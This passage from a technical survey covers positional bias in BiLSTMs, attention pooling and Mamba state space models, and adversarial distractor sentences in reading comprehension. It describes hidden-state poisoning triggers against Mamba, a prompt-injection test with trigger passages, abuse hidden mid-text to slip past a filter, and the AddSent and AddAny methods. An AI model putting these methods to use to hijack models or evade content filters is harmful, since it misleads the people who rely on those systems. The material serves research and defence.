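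Pooling gives the gradient a direct path to the middle of the input during training, and it also gives the final layer direct access to the middle at test time. Comparing pooled and plain classifiers can't show how much of the improvement comes from each, which is a weakness of the evidence.

### Learning and capacity

A network may fail at a task because no setting of its weights would solve it, or because training does not find a setting that would. According to IIT Delhi's lecture slides *Recurrent Neural Networks*, the simplest recurrent networks can provably approximate any nonlinear dynamical system to any accuracy, given enough hidden units, but they are very hard to train in practice because their gradients vanish or explode.

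The LSTM equations allow weights that would handle the both-ends setting in a plain BiLSTM. The input gate would have to stay nearly shut at encyclopaedia words and open at words of praise or complaint, and the forget gate would have to stay near 0.999 for the entries that record sentiment. The input gate matters as much as the forget gate, because a cell that forgets nothing also accumulates whatever the input gate admits from 480 words of Wikipedia.

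Several results suggest that the BiLSTM loses the middle because of difficulty in learning rather than a lack of capacity. The vanishing ratio improves with training, and with enough examples the plain BiLSTM learned from the middle of short texts and of the paragraphs in the pronoun task. But none of these networks had to carry sentiment across 240 irrelevant words, so the results are only indirect evidence that a BiLSTM has enough capacity for long reviews.

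A simple test would be to repeat the both-ends experiment with a starting forget bias of 5 or more. A bias of 5 gives a forget gate of about 0.993, which leaves roughly a fifth of the signal after 240 steps. If accuracy rose well above 50% with nothing else changed, the model must already have had the capacity, and poor gradient flow would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If accuracy stayed at chance, the result would be harder to interpret, since a cell that starts out forgetting almost nothing may fill up with Wikipedia text before the input gate learns to keep it out.

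Recurrent language models show a related bias. They too often make a verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject. A Stanford lecture (2020) suggests that vanishing gradients may be the reason, because they bias training toward the most recent words.

### A direct path to every word

With pooling, the gradient can go from s to any word in one step. The size of that step depends on the method (for max-attention, the paths through its query are left out):

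```
mean-pooling     direct part of ∂s/∂hₜ = 1/n

max-pooling      direct part of ∂s(i)/∂hₜ(i) = 1 if word t has the largest value, else 0

attention        direct part of ∂s/∂hₜ = αₜ ( I + (hₜ − s) qᵀ )
```

With mean-pooling, every word of a 720-word input gets 1/720 of the gradient at s. This uniformly small gradient does little harm because Adam, the training algorithm that Maini and colleagues used, rescales the steps. Rescaling doesn't help the middle words of a plain BiLSTM, because an LSTM uses the same weights at every position. The contributions from all the words add up to a single gradient per weight, and rescaling that total doesn't change the middle words' tiny share of it.

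Max-pooling sends the full gradient for each entry of the pooled vector to the one word that supplied the largest value. Other words get a gradient for that entry only through the recurrence, which carries it well enough over short distances. In an untrained network, the words that supply the largest values should be scattered over the whole text. That would explain why the gradient curve is flat when averaged across texts, even though the gradient in any single text is uneven.

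The attention formula, where I is the identity matrix, has two parts because a change in hₜ affects both what word t contributes to the average and how well the word matches the query q, and therefore its weight. Both parts are proportional to αₜ. If q starts out small, all the weights are close to 1/n and attention behaves like mean-pooling. Later, a word that has lost its weight also loses most of its gradient, so if the query gives high weight to the wrong words, training may be slow to correct it. That could be one reason attention did poorly with 1,000 examples on some of the datasets. Max-attention is less exposed to this problem because it has no learned query.

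### What padding does to the pooled vector

A direct path for learning does not guarantee that the pooled vector stays the same when someone adds text. Suppose an input has R relevant words and A added words, and attention scores every relevant word higher than every added word by the same gap Δ. The relevant words then get this share of the weight:

```
share = R·e^Δ / (R·e^Δ + A)
```

Mean-pooling corresponds to a gap of zero. For 100 relevant words, the formula gives:

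| Method | 200 added words | 2,000 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooling | 33% | 5% |
| Attention, gap of 3 | 91% | 50% |
| Attention, gap of 5.3 | 99% | 91% |

The gap has to grow by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to keep the share constant when the added text grows tenfold. A modest gap can therefore offset a lot of added text, but any fixed gap is eventually too small if the text keeps growing.

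The gap also has to exist, and a query learned only from film reviews may not produce one for encyclopaedia words. Training on lengthened reviews rewards the network for widening the gap.

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value for each entry of s, so added words don't dilute the relevant ones as they would in an average. An entry changes only if some added word has a higher value than every relevant word, or if the added text changes the hidden states of the relevant words, as it may near the boundary. An entry that responds strongly to praise will rarely get a higher value from a sentence about a river. For an entry that responds equally to both kinds of text, 200 added words would supply the largest value about two times in three. That does little harm if the final layer gives such entries little weight.

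Performance on clean text is a poor guide to how well a pooling method handles irrelevant text. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026) compared pooling methods in a BiLSTM on text without added sentences. The model's predictions had an average correlation with the true scores of 0.270 under mean-pooling and 0.254 under attention, a difference far smaller than the spread between the 40 runs. Mean-pooling might still be the weaker method on inputs that are two-thirds irrelevant text, even though these results and its simplicity favor it.

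### Why attention spreads out on long inputs

The tendency of attention to thin out is a general property of the softmax function. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight of every single item must fall in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. The paper also demonstrates it on an attention network trained on sets of at most 16 items. On larger sets, the weights drifted toward equal shares for all items. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) gives a bound for any one weight:

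```
largest weight ≤ e^δ / n      (δ = range of the scores)
```

With a range of 3 and 720 words, no word can get more than 2.8% of the weight.

The theorem also applies to attention over a BiLSTM. The entries of an LSTM's hidden state always lie between −1 and 1, and the query is fixed after training, so the scores hₜ · q have fixed bounds. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem. If the scores span a range of 20, e^δ is nearly 500 million, and the bound is irrelevant for any text a person would write. Trained attention still classified reviews well when two thirds of the input was Wikipedia text, so the gap between its scores was evidently large enough at that length.

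One remedy is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and at zero the highest-scoring item gets all the weight. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested fixed and falling temperatures on tables of cards. The best fixed temperature for tables of 8 cards began to fail at 48 cards, and the best one for 32 cards began to fail at 256. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose gave the right answer at every size tried, up to 364 cards. The card task is much tidier than a film review, but one would expect the logarithm from the share formula above.

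Sharper attention can't correct wrong scores. The same paper trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16, then tested them at zero temperature on sets of 4,096, where they were right only 36.3% of the time. Training had left slight errors in the scores that didn't matter in small sets, but in a large set many items score closely enough for such errors to change which one is picked.

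### Random text and distractors

Max-pooling and attention resist random text because random words seldom look important. A distractor is written to look important, so max-pooling and attention can pick it out and mislead the classifier.

A max-pooled vector might have one entry that responds to praise and another that responds to complaint. If a review gives them values of 0.8 and 0.1, and the final layer subtracts complaint from praise, the result is 0.7, a positive verdict. Adding a sentence about a river might raise the complaint entry to 0.2, which would leave the verdict positive. The distractor "The sequel was a dull, tedious failure" could raise it to 0.9, making the result −0.1 and the verdict negative. One such sentence is enough, however long the review, because max-pooling does not count how many words express praise.

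Suppose attention scores 20 opinion words in a 240-word review 3 higher than the other 220. If "dull", "tedious" and "failure" score 5 higher than the ordinary words, these three take about 42% of the total weight. The wide gap in scores that protects attention against thousands of low-scoring words also gives a few high-scoring ones more influence. *SSA* (2025) describes an extreme case in transformers, where a large enough gap makes softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

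Bulk padding hurts mean-pooling most, but mean-pooling could be the hardest method to mislead with a single sentence. The distractor's seven words make up less than 3% of the average, although the LSTM may carry some of their effect into neighbouring states. These examples use invented scores, so they show only that the order of the methods could reverse.

### Word importance by position

Gradients show what a network can learn from, while Normalized Word Importance (NWI), introduced by Maini and colleagues, measures which positions a trained classifier uses. They replace a run of words, five in long texts and three in short ones, with a marker for unknown words. Replacing the words instead of deleting them keeps the others in place. They then record how much the log-probability of the correct label changes, in either direction, and repeat this for each run in the text. Finally, they normalise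 the changes within each text, stretch or compress them to 100 positions, and average them over the test set.

The published curves for long texts come from classifiers trained on 25,000 Yahoo answers and tested on inputs of 400 to 500 words. The pooled classifiers trained on ordinary answers showed no positional bias. When they were trained on answers with Wikipedia text on both sides, their curves had a clear peak in the middle, where the answer was. The plain BiLSTM responded mainly to words at the ends, even after training on 25,000 examples in which the ends were always irrelevant.

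On short inputs of 50 to 60 words in the both-ends setting, the plain BiLSTM's curve had three peaks, one over the answer in the middle and one at each end. The model had learned where the useful words were but had not learned to ignore the rest, which fits its incomplete recovery on short texts.

Because NWI is normalised, a low value means only that a position matters less than others in the same text. Changing the words there may still change the output noticeably. The method also masks only a few words at a time. If the middle of a review makes the same point several times, masking five words may change little, while replacing the whole passage could change the label.

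### Whether adversaries can exploit the middle

The paper's footnote about adversaries who attack the middle of an input is based on these findings. According to an appendix, someone could replace the middle of a text with racist or abusive sentences, and a BiLSTM-based filter would not detect them. The paper reports no such attack.

This is the both-ends setting, with the abusive sentences as the original text. Low NWI in the middle suggests that the trick would work. It also supports the earlier inference that middle insertion, which here means placing harmless sentences inside an abusive message, would have little effect.

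It is still uncertain whether the NWI results mean that an attack would succeed. A marker for an unknown word carries very little signal, whereas a slur may be one of the strongest signals an abuse filter learns. Abuse may be more like the clear clue in the pronoun task than the general tone of a film review. Many online posts are also short, and the BiLSTM loses much less of the middle in short texts. But most posts a filter processes are harmless, so a filter with no useful signal would probably label a post harmless, as the attacker wants.

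To settle this, one could train a plain BiLSTM and a max-pooled one on ordinary abuse data, then take harmless texts of various lengths and replace one sentence in each with an abusive one, testing every position from first to last. Swapping in another harmless sentence would serve as a control. If the footnote is right, the plain BiLSTM's detection rate should be high at both ends and lower in the middle, with a larger drop in longer texts, while the max-pooled model's rate should stay roughly level. For the reverse case, one could add the same amount of harmless text either in the middle of abusive messages or around them, and compare the share of labels that change.

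## State space models, the newer recurrent networks

Recurrent networks returned to language modeling in the 2020s as state space models. A state space model processes a text one token at a time and stores what it retains in a state of fixed size. Unlike a transformer, it therefore does the same amount of computation for each new token however long the text is. The best-known example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. RWKV and H3 are related models with similar update rules.

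Like LSTMs, state space models gradually lose older information as new words come in. But they usually read only from left to right and produce their output at the last token, so they are most likely to lose the start of the input rather than the middle. However, some Mamba models recall the start of a list well and the middle badly, and in very long inputs, early text can also make recent text harder to recall.

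### The state update

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, describe Mamba, RWKV and several relatives with one general update:

```
state      hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ bₜ(xₜ)
output     yₜ = cₜ(hₜ)

in Mamba   Aₜ = exp(Δₜ A)     (A negative, Δₜ positive)
```

The multipliers in Aₜ lie between 0 and 1 and scale the previous state, as the LSTM's forget gate does. The second term adds information from the current token xₜ. Unlike an LSTM's gates, Aₜ and Δₜ depend only on the current token, not on the previous state.

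Mamba computes Δₜ from the current token, a feature called selection. A small Δₜ keeps the old state nearly intact and adds almost nothing from the token, so the network can skip an irrelevant word by making Δₜ small. An LSTM has to set two gates to do the same. With A = −1, 79% of a stored value is left after 240 tokens if Δ is 0.001 at every token, but less than one ten-billionth is left if Δ is 0.1.

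In principle, then, Mamba could carry the gist of a film review across 240 words of Wikipedia, but it may not learn to, and its starting values make that harder. Wang and colleagues point out that A starts as a set of negative integers, which speeds up forgetting. For an entry that starts at −10, a Δ of 0.1 leaves only 37% of the stored value after one token.

### The recency theorem

Repeating the update from token s to token t gives the part of the state that still comes from token s. Wang and colleagues use this to bound the token's influence on the output:

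```
part of hₜ from token s  =  Aₜ · Aₜ₋₁ · … · Aₛ₊₁ · Δₛ bₛ(xₛ)

|∂yₜ/∂xₛ|  ≤  C · (A_max)^(t−s)
```

A_max is the largest multiplier in the sequence, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the distance. Token s also affects the state through Aₛ, which scales everything stored before it, but that effect passes through the same later multipliers. If all the multipliers lie strictly between 0 and 1, a token's influence falls at least exponentially with distance. The proof also assumes that inputs stay within a bounded range and that the functions involved are smooth.

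The product has the same form as the forget-gate estimate for the BiLSTM. That estimate is only a rough guide because the signal can take other routes through an LSTM. A single state space layer has none of those routes, so the product gives a strict upper limit.

The theorem doesn't give the distance at which forgetting becomes a problem. If A_max is 0.9, the factor after 1,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁴⁶, but if A_max is 0.999, the factor is still 0.37. The theorem also covers only one layer at a time, and a stack of layers can pass information further. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the influence in Mamba models of several sizes. Its logarithm fell roughly linearly with distance, both before and after training, which suggests that the bias comes from the design and not only the training text.

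### Noise on images read as pixels

To test how this affects a classifier, Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They turned each 32 × 32-pixel image into a sequence of 1,024 tokens, one per pixel, so each row of the image became 32 tokens. They read the predicted label from an extra token at the end. They trained the networks on clean images, then replaced some pixels in the test images with random noise.

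| Model | No noise | First 32 tokens | Middle 32 tokens | Last 32 tokens | Last 96 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 51.5% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 40.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 60.3% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 53.5% | 43.1% |

Noise on the bottom row lowered Mamba's accuracy to near the 10% expected from guessing, while noise on the top row lowered it by less than two points. The transformer lost only 4.5 points without the bottom row, so that row can't contain most of what identifies a horse or a ship. Mamba must have failed mainly because the noise overwhelmed the information its state held about the other 31 rows.

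The middle row falls in between, where Mamba lost 16 points. This result is harder to interpret because the middle of a picture usually shows the object itself, and the transformer lost 8 points there too. H3 was much less sensitive to noise at the end than Mamba or RWKV, so the size of the effect varies widely within the family.

Wang and colleagues also replaced a quarter or nearly half of each image with pixels from an image of another class, such as horses. The state space models chose that class much more often when the replaced pixels came last than when they came first. The transformer was about equally vulnerable at both ends.

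These experiments differ from the Wikipedia tests in that the tokens were pixels, the researchers overwrote tokens instead of adding them, and the networks had only three layers and were trained without noise. The results are evidence of a strong bias toward the end of the input, but they don't measure the error rate on text.

### Where the label is taken from

A plain BiLSTM takes its output from both ends of the input, and a typical state space classifier takes it from the last token. For a film review of 240 words with 480 words of Wikipedia, the designs give these distances between the nearest word of the review and the nearest point of output:

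| Placement of the Wikipedia text | Plain BiLSTM | State space model, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 0 words | 0 words |
| After the review | 0 words | 480 words |
| Half on each side | 240 words | 240 words |
| Inserted in the middle of the review | 0 words | 0 words |

State space models should therefore struggle most in the one-end setting when the added text comes after the review. This placement is also the easiest for an outsider to produce, since it takes only a long footer. When the text is inserted in the middle, the second half of the review is still next to the output, but the first half is nearly 500 words further back.

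Wang and colleagues tested retrieval in language models by hiding a false statement, such as one that gives Madrid as the capital of France, at different points in a long document and then asking about it. Mistral-7B, a transformer, found the statement about equally well wherever it was placed. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a state space model, did well when it was near the end and worse when it was near the beginning. The models also differ in training, since Mamba-Codestral specialises in programming, so recurrence may not explain the whole gap.

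*Maximally-Informative Retrieval for State Space Model Generation* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison because it changes only the order of the documents. Mamba-2 models of three sizes answered questions from four datasets, with the most relevant document either first or last. The correct answer was more likely with that document last in all twelve comparisons. For the largest model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the documents lowered the loss on the correct answer by 1.19 when the most relevant one came last and by 0.33 when it came first.

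Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to reconstruct whole texts from Mamba's final state. For the smallest model, the score for overlap with the original fell from 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens to 66.6 for texts of 256. They report that the model lost tokens at the beginning up to six times as often as tokens at the end, although they write in a caption that later positions had more errors. The losses also depended on the kind of word. In news text, about half of all numbers were missing from the smallest model's reconstructions. Adding the same footer to two reviews of equal length could therefore make the model lose more of one than of the other.

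### A strong start and a weak middle

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B lists of short statements like "Mike likes Sara" and asked for the object of one of them. The models recalled statements best at both the start and the end of the list, and worst in the middle. The drop in the middle was larger when every statement used the same verb.

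The researchers traced the strong recall of the start of the list to a small number of channels, which each store part of Mamba's state. In most entries of these channels, at least 70% of the information stored from the first tokens remained at the end of the list. Wiping these channels at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while wiping the same number of randomly chosen channels made little difference.

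This is compatible with the theorem, which allows very slow forgetting if some multipliers are close to 1. But it weakens a claim that Wang and colleagues draw from their image results. They argue that language models of this kind are especially easy to manipulate with instructions at the end of the input, because the operator's instructions come first. A trained language model may retain its first tokens much better than a three-layer image classifier does. Even with these channels, though, random tokens between the list and the question lowered recall at every position, especially for the most recent statements.

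The list results suggest that Mamba might also struggle when irrelevant text is added to both ends of an input. But copying a name from a list requires much more precision than judging whether a review is favourable, since a review usually expresses the same opinion several times.

### Failure to forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stuffed Mamba* that Mamba-2 often doesn't forget enough earlier text, so irrelevant text added before the original may still do harm. They hid a five-digit number in a long, repetitive text and asked Mamba-2 models of different sizes to repeat it. All but the smallest model did this almost perfectly in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, the length used in training. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero, even for numbers near the end.

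If the models had simply lost old information, the recent numbers would have been safe. Chen and colleagues explain the failure by interference. When Mamba-2 looks up what it stored at token s, the result has two parts:

```
yₜ = α(s,t) (Cₜ · Bₛ) xₛ  +  Σᵢ α(i,t) (Cₜ · Bᵢ) xᵢ      (i ≠ s)
```

Here α(i,t) is the share of token i's entry that survives at token t, Bᵢ is the direction in which the model stored it, and Cₜ is the direction of the query. If the storage directions are perpendicular, the second part is zero and the model gets back a clean copy of xₛ. But a state of fixed size has a limited number of perpendicular directions. Once the model stores more tokens than that, their entries overlap and every surviving token adds some error.

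The models forgot too little to keep this error down. In one layer, three of the first eight heads (units that store information in parallel) retained over 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 tokens. Their average multiplier must have been above 0.9999996, so the recency theorem barely limits them at ordinary lengths. Making the models forget more, without retraining them, improved their predictions on long texts.

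Chen and colleagues trace the problem to training texts that are too short to fill the state, so the model can do well in training without learning to forget. As one model trained on sequences of 512 tokens, its recall improved within that length and worsened beyond it. The training length needed to learn forgetting grew in proportion to the size of the state. After further training on longer texts, a model with 370 million parameters retrieved the number almost perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens.

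Text added before the original text can therefore also do harm, but through a different mechanism and probably only when the input is much longer than the training texts. For an input of a few hundred words, text added at the end is still the bigger risk.

### Inputs that overwrite the state

The same selection that lets Mamba skip a word also lets a few words erase its memory. A token with a large Δ multiplies the old state by a number near 0 and adds a lot of new material. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) searched for short sequences with this effect. After the most effective six-token sequence, the state in Mamba's first layer pointed in almost the same direction whether or not other text had come before the sequence (cosine similarity 0.997). Mamba can't go back to earlier words once its state has lost them,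 whereas a transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token that later tokens can't overwrite.

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the damage with prompts built from abstracts of scientific papers. Each prompt had a target abstract, then a short trigger text, six other abstracts, and two true-or-false questions about the target. The seven triggers were in ordinary language and required no access to the model. On the scale below, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

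| Model | Design | No trigger | With the seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | State space model | 0.242 | 0.017 to 0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004 to 0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983 to 1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Mamba with attention layers | 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average. Its plain accuracy fell from about 62% without a trigger to about 51% with the worst one. The drop was statistically significant for five of the seven triggers. Even the prompts without a trigger had six irrelevant abstracts before the questions, which may already have lowered the score.

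Some triggers include an instruction to disregard the earlier text, and a model that followed it would also do badly. To separate the two explanations, Le Mercier and colleagues compared two versions of a fake completed reply. Mamba's accuracy fell by 7.5 points with the version about deleting the earlier material and by 5.4 points with a version that had harmless content. Most of the drop therefore doesn't depend on an instruction to forget.

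The evidence for a contrast with transformers is weaker than it appears in the table. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it performed close to chance from the start, so its performance had little room to fall. SmolLM3 started well above chance and its performance barely dropped, but it also had instruction training, which Mamba lacked. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of similar size with such training, and they base their argument on the mechanism instead.

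The mechanism isn't fully understood either. Triggers optimised to overwrite the first layer mostly did less damage than those in ordinary language. The damage correlated most strongly with the size of the output vectors in the middle layers just after the trigger. In one layer, the correlation between that size and the score was −0.97.

### Learning to ignore irrelevant tokens

The networks in the work on noise and overwriting had not been trained to cope with such inputs. Two theoretical studies examine what a one-layer Mamba learns when its training data includes irrelevant material, and their results are more encouraging.

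Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, analysed prompts with labeled examples followed by a new case to classify. Some examples contained an extra pattern and had random labels. In their model, the gate gives example i this weight:

```
weight of example i = σ(w·pᵢ) · (1 − σ(w·pᵢ₊₁)) · … · (1 − σ(w·p_query))
```

Here pᵢ is the vector for example i and w is the trained weights. If training pushes σ close to 0 for corrupted examples, they get almost no weight and leave the weight of earlier examples intact. Li and colleagues prove that Mamba can then stay accurate even when nearly all the examples are corrupted, whereas a simplified transformer without the gate fails when half are corrupted. The guarantee holds only if the corruption resembles the corruption in the training data. The formula also keeps the recency bias, since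 every uncorrupted example reduces the weight of those before it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary classification with artificial data. During training, the network's weights aligned more and more with the features that determined the label, while their alignment with irrelevant features hardly changed. Features in real text aren't so neatly separated, so these studies mostly show that Mamba's design doesn't prevent it from learning to skip added text.

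### Pooling in Mamba text classifiers

Wang and colleagues had the image classifiers predict the label from the last token to expose the recency bias. They note that averaging over all positions, or putting the output token in the middle of the sequence, is generally more robust. The same remedy worked for the BiLSTM.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, compared ways of getting a label from a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters. They left the model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. On IMDb reviews of up to 512 tokens, mean-pooling reached 87.2%, while a version that used only the output at the end of every 32-token block reached 73.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the two versions combine their vectors differently, so the gap only roughly indicates what pooling contributes.

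The raw final state did worst on a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where the classifier gave every sentence the same label. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the final states pointing in almost the same direction for every text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. That explanation is incomplete, because the raw state still gave 79.0% accuracy on short film-review sentences, compared with 84.4% for mean-pooling. The small differences between states evidently contained usable information about sentiment.

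Wagh and Singh added no irrelevant text to their inputs. If the BiLSTM results carry over to Mamba, mean-pooling would keep it from losing a review that comes before a long footer, but would still dilute the review unless training included such footers.

### Fixed channels and hybrids

Wang and colleagues propose changing the state by fixing two multipliers in each channel. They set one to 1, so that its state entry never decays, and the other to 0, so that its entry holds only the current token. The multiplier of 1 breaks the theorem's assumption, so the bound no longer applies. The multiplier of 0 counters the tendency of vectors for different tokens to become more alike as layers are added.

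They tested this on sequences of 1,024 tokens in which the model had to recall the value paired with a given key. With 256 pairs to remember, an ordinary four-layer Mamba got 33.5% right, and one with both fixed entries got 81.6%. They don't report testing whether the change also protects a classifier from noise or added text. An entry that never decays also keeps every irrelevant word the network writes to it, so on very long inputs it could worsen the interference that Chen and colleagues describe.

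Hybrid models combine state space layers with attention layers, which can access words that the state has lost. In Jamba-1.7-Mini, which has 52 billion parameters, seven eighths of the layers are Mamba layers, yet the seven triggers had almost no effect on the model. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid built on Mamba-2, scored 0.892 without a trigger. One trigger lowered that score to 0.683, but the other six didn't lower it.

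The evidence that hybrids inherit the weakness is mixed. An optimised trigger containing a special control token reduced Jamba's score to zero, but it did the same to the transformer Pythia, so the result doesn't show a weakness specific to recurrence. Le Mercier and colleagues rely more on a test of prompt injection, in which text inside the input tries to switch the model to a different task. Putting a trigger-like passage before the injected instruction raised the success rate against Jamba from 0.49 to 0.74. The rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 against a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 against one with 70 billion. Jamba was the most affected, but the three models differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Mamba layers.

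Another option is to leave the model unchanged and monitor its internal vectors for signs of overwriting. Le Mercier and colleagues report that such a detector, developed in follow-up work on résumé screening, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 99.3% on whole documents and 91.6% on triggers with an unfamiliar structure.

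## Distractor sentences in reading comprehension and inference

The Wikipedia sentences that misled the plain BiLSTM were unrelated to the reviews, and they misled it through their amount and position. A single sentence can mislead a model as much if someone writes it to resemble the evidence the model relies on. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one such sentence to each paragraph in a question-answering test, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. This experiment and those that followed it date from 2017 to 2020, and large language models have since replaced the systems they tested, so the scores are now of historical interest.

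### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph, and a system has to pick out that run. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers:

```
precision = shared words / words in the system's answer
recall    = shared words / words in the correct answer
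F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the system picks "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. "Jeff Dean" would score 0. The published figures are averages over many questions.

AddSent, Jia and Liang's main method, produces a sentence that looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. Their example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

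1. AddSent changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with the word that has the nearest GloVe vector. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
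4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the grammar. Three others then remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

AddSent tries each remaining version on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random, so it needs no access to the system.

Jia and Liang put the distractor after the paragraph's last sentence, which is the one-end setting. They avoided the middle because a new sentence there could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to, and the start because readers expect the first sentence to state the topic.

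### Results on sixteen systems

Jia and Liang developed their methods on two designs, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each in a single version and an ensemble that combines several copies. Both designs are recurrent networks with attention. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, describe BiDAF as a BiLSTM with attention layers that relate the paragraph to the question. These are the F1 scores on 1,000 questions, including two further methods, AddAny and AddCommon, which add strings of words instead of sentences:

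| System | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4% | 27.3% | 39.0% | 7.6% | 38.9% |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4% | 29.4% | 41.8% | 11.7% | 51.0% |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5% | 34.3% | 45.7% | 4.8% | 41.7% |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0% | 34.2% | 46.9% | 2.7% | 52.6% |

The other twelve systems, which were not used to develop the method, did little better. Most of them also combined recurrent layers with attention. A version of Mnemonic Reader scored highest under AddSent, at 46.6%. The only non-neural system, a logistic regression baseline, fell from 50.4% to 23.2%, so neither recurrence nor attention is necessary for this failure. The sixteen systems averaged about 47% under AddOneSent, so most of the drop in scores required no knowledge of the system being attacked.

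When a distractor turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main systems took their new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. They seem to have matched words in the question with words in the text. The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to resist a distractor when the paragraph repeated part of the question exactly. The two shared four consecutive words in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves few others for the distractor to share.

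Jia and Liang tested whether the added sentences also mislead people by giving the same paragraphs to crowdworkers and taking a majority vote of three. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under AddSent, but AddSent reports the worst result over as many as five versions of each paragraph, so people have up to five chances to make an ordinary slip. With AddOneSent, where they have one chance, they scored 89.2%. Only 27.3% of their wrong answers under AddSent came from the added sentence. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found one in which the distractor could count as an answer, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

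### AddAny

AddAny drops the requirement that the added text be a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one at a time. For each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that most reduces the system's expected score:

```
expected F1 = Σ P(a | paragraph + added words, question) · F1(a, correct answer)
              (sum over all possible answers a)
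```

The search can take thousands of queries per question and needs the system's probabilities, not just its answers. It reduced the average F1 of the four main systems from 75.7% to 6.7%. AddCommon, which runs the same search without drawing on the question's words, still reduced it to 46.1%.

Jia and Liang checked 100 examples from AddAny, which adds gibberish to a passage, and found none in which the added text contradicted the correct answer. They did not test people on AddAny examples.

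AddAny's word strings were much less effective on systems they weren't built for. The BiDAF ensemble scored 2.7% on its own strings but between 46.4% and 60.9% on those built for the other three systems. AddSent's sentences carried over better because they exploit a habit that many networks share rather than the quirks of one. The ensemble scored 34.2% on the sentences built for it and at most 39.1% on those built for the others. Three years later, Aspillaga and colleagues tried both methods on the transformer BERT, counting only answers that were exactly right. BERT's score fell from 82.5% to 55.9% with AddSent, and to 71.4% with the most harmful of the AddAny sets built for older systems.

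### The position of the distractor

Jia and Liang also retrained BiDAF with a distractor added to each training paragraph. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, but fell to 39.2% when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the familiar fake answers.

That test changed two things at once. Wang and Bansal (2018) separated them in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, using a stronger version of BiDAF with an extra attention layer and context-dependent word vectors. About a fifth of the training examples contained distractors. Except for the first, the rows below differ only in where the training distractors were placed.

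| Distractor in training | F1, tested with distractor at the end | F1, tested with distractor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 41.5% |
| Always first | 60.2% | 79.8% |
| Always last | 79.5% | 52.0% |
| Always third sentence | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| Always sixth sentence | 77.7% | 64.4% |
| Always in the middle | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Random place | 76.3% | 77.4% |

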